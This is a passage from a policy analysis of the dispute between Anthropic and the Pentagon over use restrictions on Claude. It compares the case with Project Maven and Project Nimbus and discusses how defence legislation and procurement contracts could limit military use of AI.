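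Google's withdrawal also did not stop Project Maven. Other contractors continued the work, and Palantir's Maven Smart System later included Claude. In 2018 Google was contributing engineers' work to a particular system, so when it left, the Pentagon lost work it still needed. An isolated frontier model, by contrast, is complete on delivery and can do many unrelated tasks. If its developer leaves, the agency loses future versions but can keep using the copy it has.

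Google's protesting employees wanted the company to leave the project, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon but exclude two uses. The Pentagon also did not designate Google a security risk for leaving. Maven therefore offers little guidance on what a government may do to a supplier that stays and insists on terms.

Project Nimbus is a closer comparison on contract terms. In 2021 Israel awarded Google and Amazon a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion to serve government ministries and other public bodies. In October 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported from leaked documents that the companies could not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if its use broke their terms of service. Google has said that the ministries using its cloud agree to comply with its terms. Both accounts could be true if the terms apply but the companies have given up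 the right to suspend or restrict access when those terms are broken.

Nimbus limits the supplier in almost the opposite way to Claude Gov. Google and Amazon operate the data centres, so they could technically cut off a customer, but the contract reportedly forbids it. Anthropic's contract prohibited certain uses, but the company had no technical means of cutting off access. An agency that wanted complete freedom from its supplier would ask for both the Nimbus terms and an isolated copy of the model.

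The reported terms resemble GSA's March draft, which also combined an irrevocable licence with a rule overriding the supplier's terms. There is no evidence that GSA copied them, and similar aims can produce similar wording. Microsoft was able to disable services for Israel's defence ministry in 2025, so Nimbus did not set the terms for every cloud company there.

### What people expected suppliers to do

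Trade associations that opposed the Pentagon's designation said in their April brief that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. They reported that the designation had already led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members sell to the government and wanted the court to rule for Anthropic, so the associations had reason to stress the damage, but they were also well placed to know about it.

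Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, predicted in a brief filed on 20 October that developers would drop safeguards. They argued that no company could keep its promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted by MeriTalk. Several of them had run the kinds of agencies that would use these models. As reported, the brief makes an argument about incentives and does not identify a company that has removed a safeguard because of the ruling.

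Both predictions are unlikely to come true for the same company, since a company that leaves the defence market has less reason to weaken its safeguards. Across the industry, both could come true if cautious companies leave and the rest accept the Pentagon's terms, in which case the military would depend on the suppliers least inclined to object.

The largest suppliers have not left. Eight companies reached agreements with the Pentagon two months after Hegseth announced the designation, and even Anthropic signed a new agreement with GSA in October. When large companies disliked GSA's terms, they lobbied to change them. Palantir, for example, asked the agency to withdraw its proposal. But these companies have lawyers and other income. A start-up that decided not to bid would probably never announce it, so the trade associations' prediction could be right about smaller suppliers without anyone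 noticing. A count of bidders for the next round of Pentagon AI contracts would be better evidence.

The record on safeguards is mixed. Google reportedly has to adjust its filters, which is consistent with the former officials' prediction, but the company had started loosening its position on military work the year before. OpenAI said it would not supply a model without safety guardrails, and Anthropic kept its two prohibitions and lost its Pentagon business as a result. Trained refusals are the safeguards most likely to disappear quietly, because a developer can relax them in the next government model without telling the public. An agency that tests successive models with the same prompts could measure any such change if it kept and published the refusal rates.

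The Pentagon and its supporters see much of this pressure as legitimate because they think no supplier should be able to constrain a lawful operation. They would therefore welcome a supplier dropping its restrictions or leaving. Foretek (2026) reported in November that a think tank aligned with Trump had urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose. A government should take a developer's warnings seriously, but a warning that a model is dangerous is also a reason to keep its safeguards, and it does not show that Anthropic is a more dangerous supplier than its competitors.

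The government's argument is strongest against restrictions that reflect only the developer's moral views and weaker against refusals that exist because the model makes mistakes. The D.C. Circuit majority focused on what a developer does to its model rather than why, so a company that fears designation has no clear way to tell which refusals are safe to keep. It may remove both kinds, and the Pentagon would lose some protection it would have wanted.

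### Limits set by legislation

Congress could settle some of these questions for every supplier at once. Any new statute restricting military AI would narrow what an all-lawful-uses clause permits, without anyone renegotiating a contract. For example, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would generally forbid the Pentagon to use AI to compile files on Americans. If it passed, neither OpenAI's contract nor Google's would permit that use. The Pentagon would also have to obey the law when using an open-weight model, where there is no developer to object.

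A developer might not accept some of the bill's exceptions, such as the one for credible threats. But the bill would keep congressional committees informed of new uses, which Anthropic's contract could not do.

The annual defence bill is a more likely route. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both chambers' versions as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The House's version would require guidelines for AI that influences decisions about force. The House passed it by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but a week earlier Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version over the war with Iran and the bill's cost (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions in mid-October, the Senate's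 was still the one its committee had approved. The final text was not public in early December.

The Senate committee's draft would write much of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, into law. This matters because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. At a Senate hearing in May, Emil Michael said the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected such policies to change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He gave practical reasons, including that a missile defence system might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch.

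A statute requiring human control of autonomous weapons would also strengthen OpenAI's contract. The contract's limit on directing such weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies, so a later policy change would not loosen the limit, but the published clauses leave that in doubt. With a statute, the limit would hold on either reading until Congress changed the law.

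Both versions of the bill would also speed up military use of AI. The House wants a framework for approving and deploying models faster on the Pentagon's platforms (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate committee would have the department build a system for using AI agents throughout its organisation and let it create a separate command for autonomous systems (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges legislators to include strong safeguards in the final bill. Congress will make the problem harder if negotiators keep the faster-deployment measures and drop the restrictions.

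### Can a contract stand in for a law?

There is a good case that procurement contracts are a poor substitute for law. A contract binds only its parties, so the Pentagon could escape Anthropic's prohibitions by switching to other companies' models. Much of the text may be secret, as with Google's classified agreement, and the parties can change it without telling the public. Someone under unlawful government surveillance usually cannot sue over a breach of the developer's contract. The strength of the terms also depends on how badly the government needs that developer at the time, not on how much protection the public needs.

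The main reply is that a contract can take effect sooner than a law. OpenAI and the Pentagon added the ban on tracking Americans through purchased data two days after OpenAI published its first extracts. Gillibrand introduced her bill in June, and it had not passed six months later. During such a delay, an agency may use a model in ways that legislators have never considered.

Contracts can also show whether a rule is workable. The California court found that the Pentagon used Claude for almost a year under Anthropic's two prohibitions without recording a security concern about them. Legislators who want similar limits can point to that experience when officials warn that any restriction would be unworkable.

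But speed also helps those who want weaker limits. Within about two months of Trump's order to stop using Claude, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies that accepted lawful use as the standard. Repealing a statute would have taken much longer.

Misuse in a closed network would be hard to detect even if a law prohibited it, because an analyst can conceal an unlawful search as easily as a breach of contract. But inspectors general and congressional committees can demand records from the Pentagon, while a developer usually has only the rights it negotiated.

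Some limits are still better suited to contracts, because Congress cannot write a new statute for each model. If a developer finds that its model confuses ambulances with military trucks, it should be able to forbid targeting with that version and allow it with a better version that passes the developer's tests. Limits on surveillance are different because people need protection from it regardless of which company's model the government uses or how accurate that model is.
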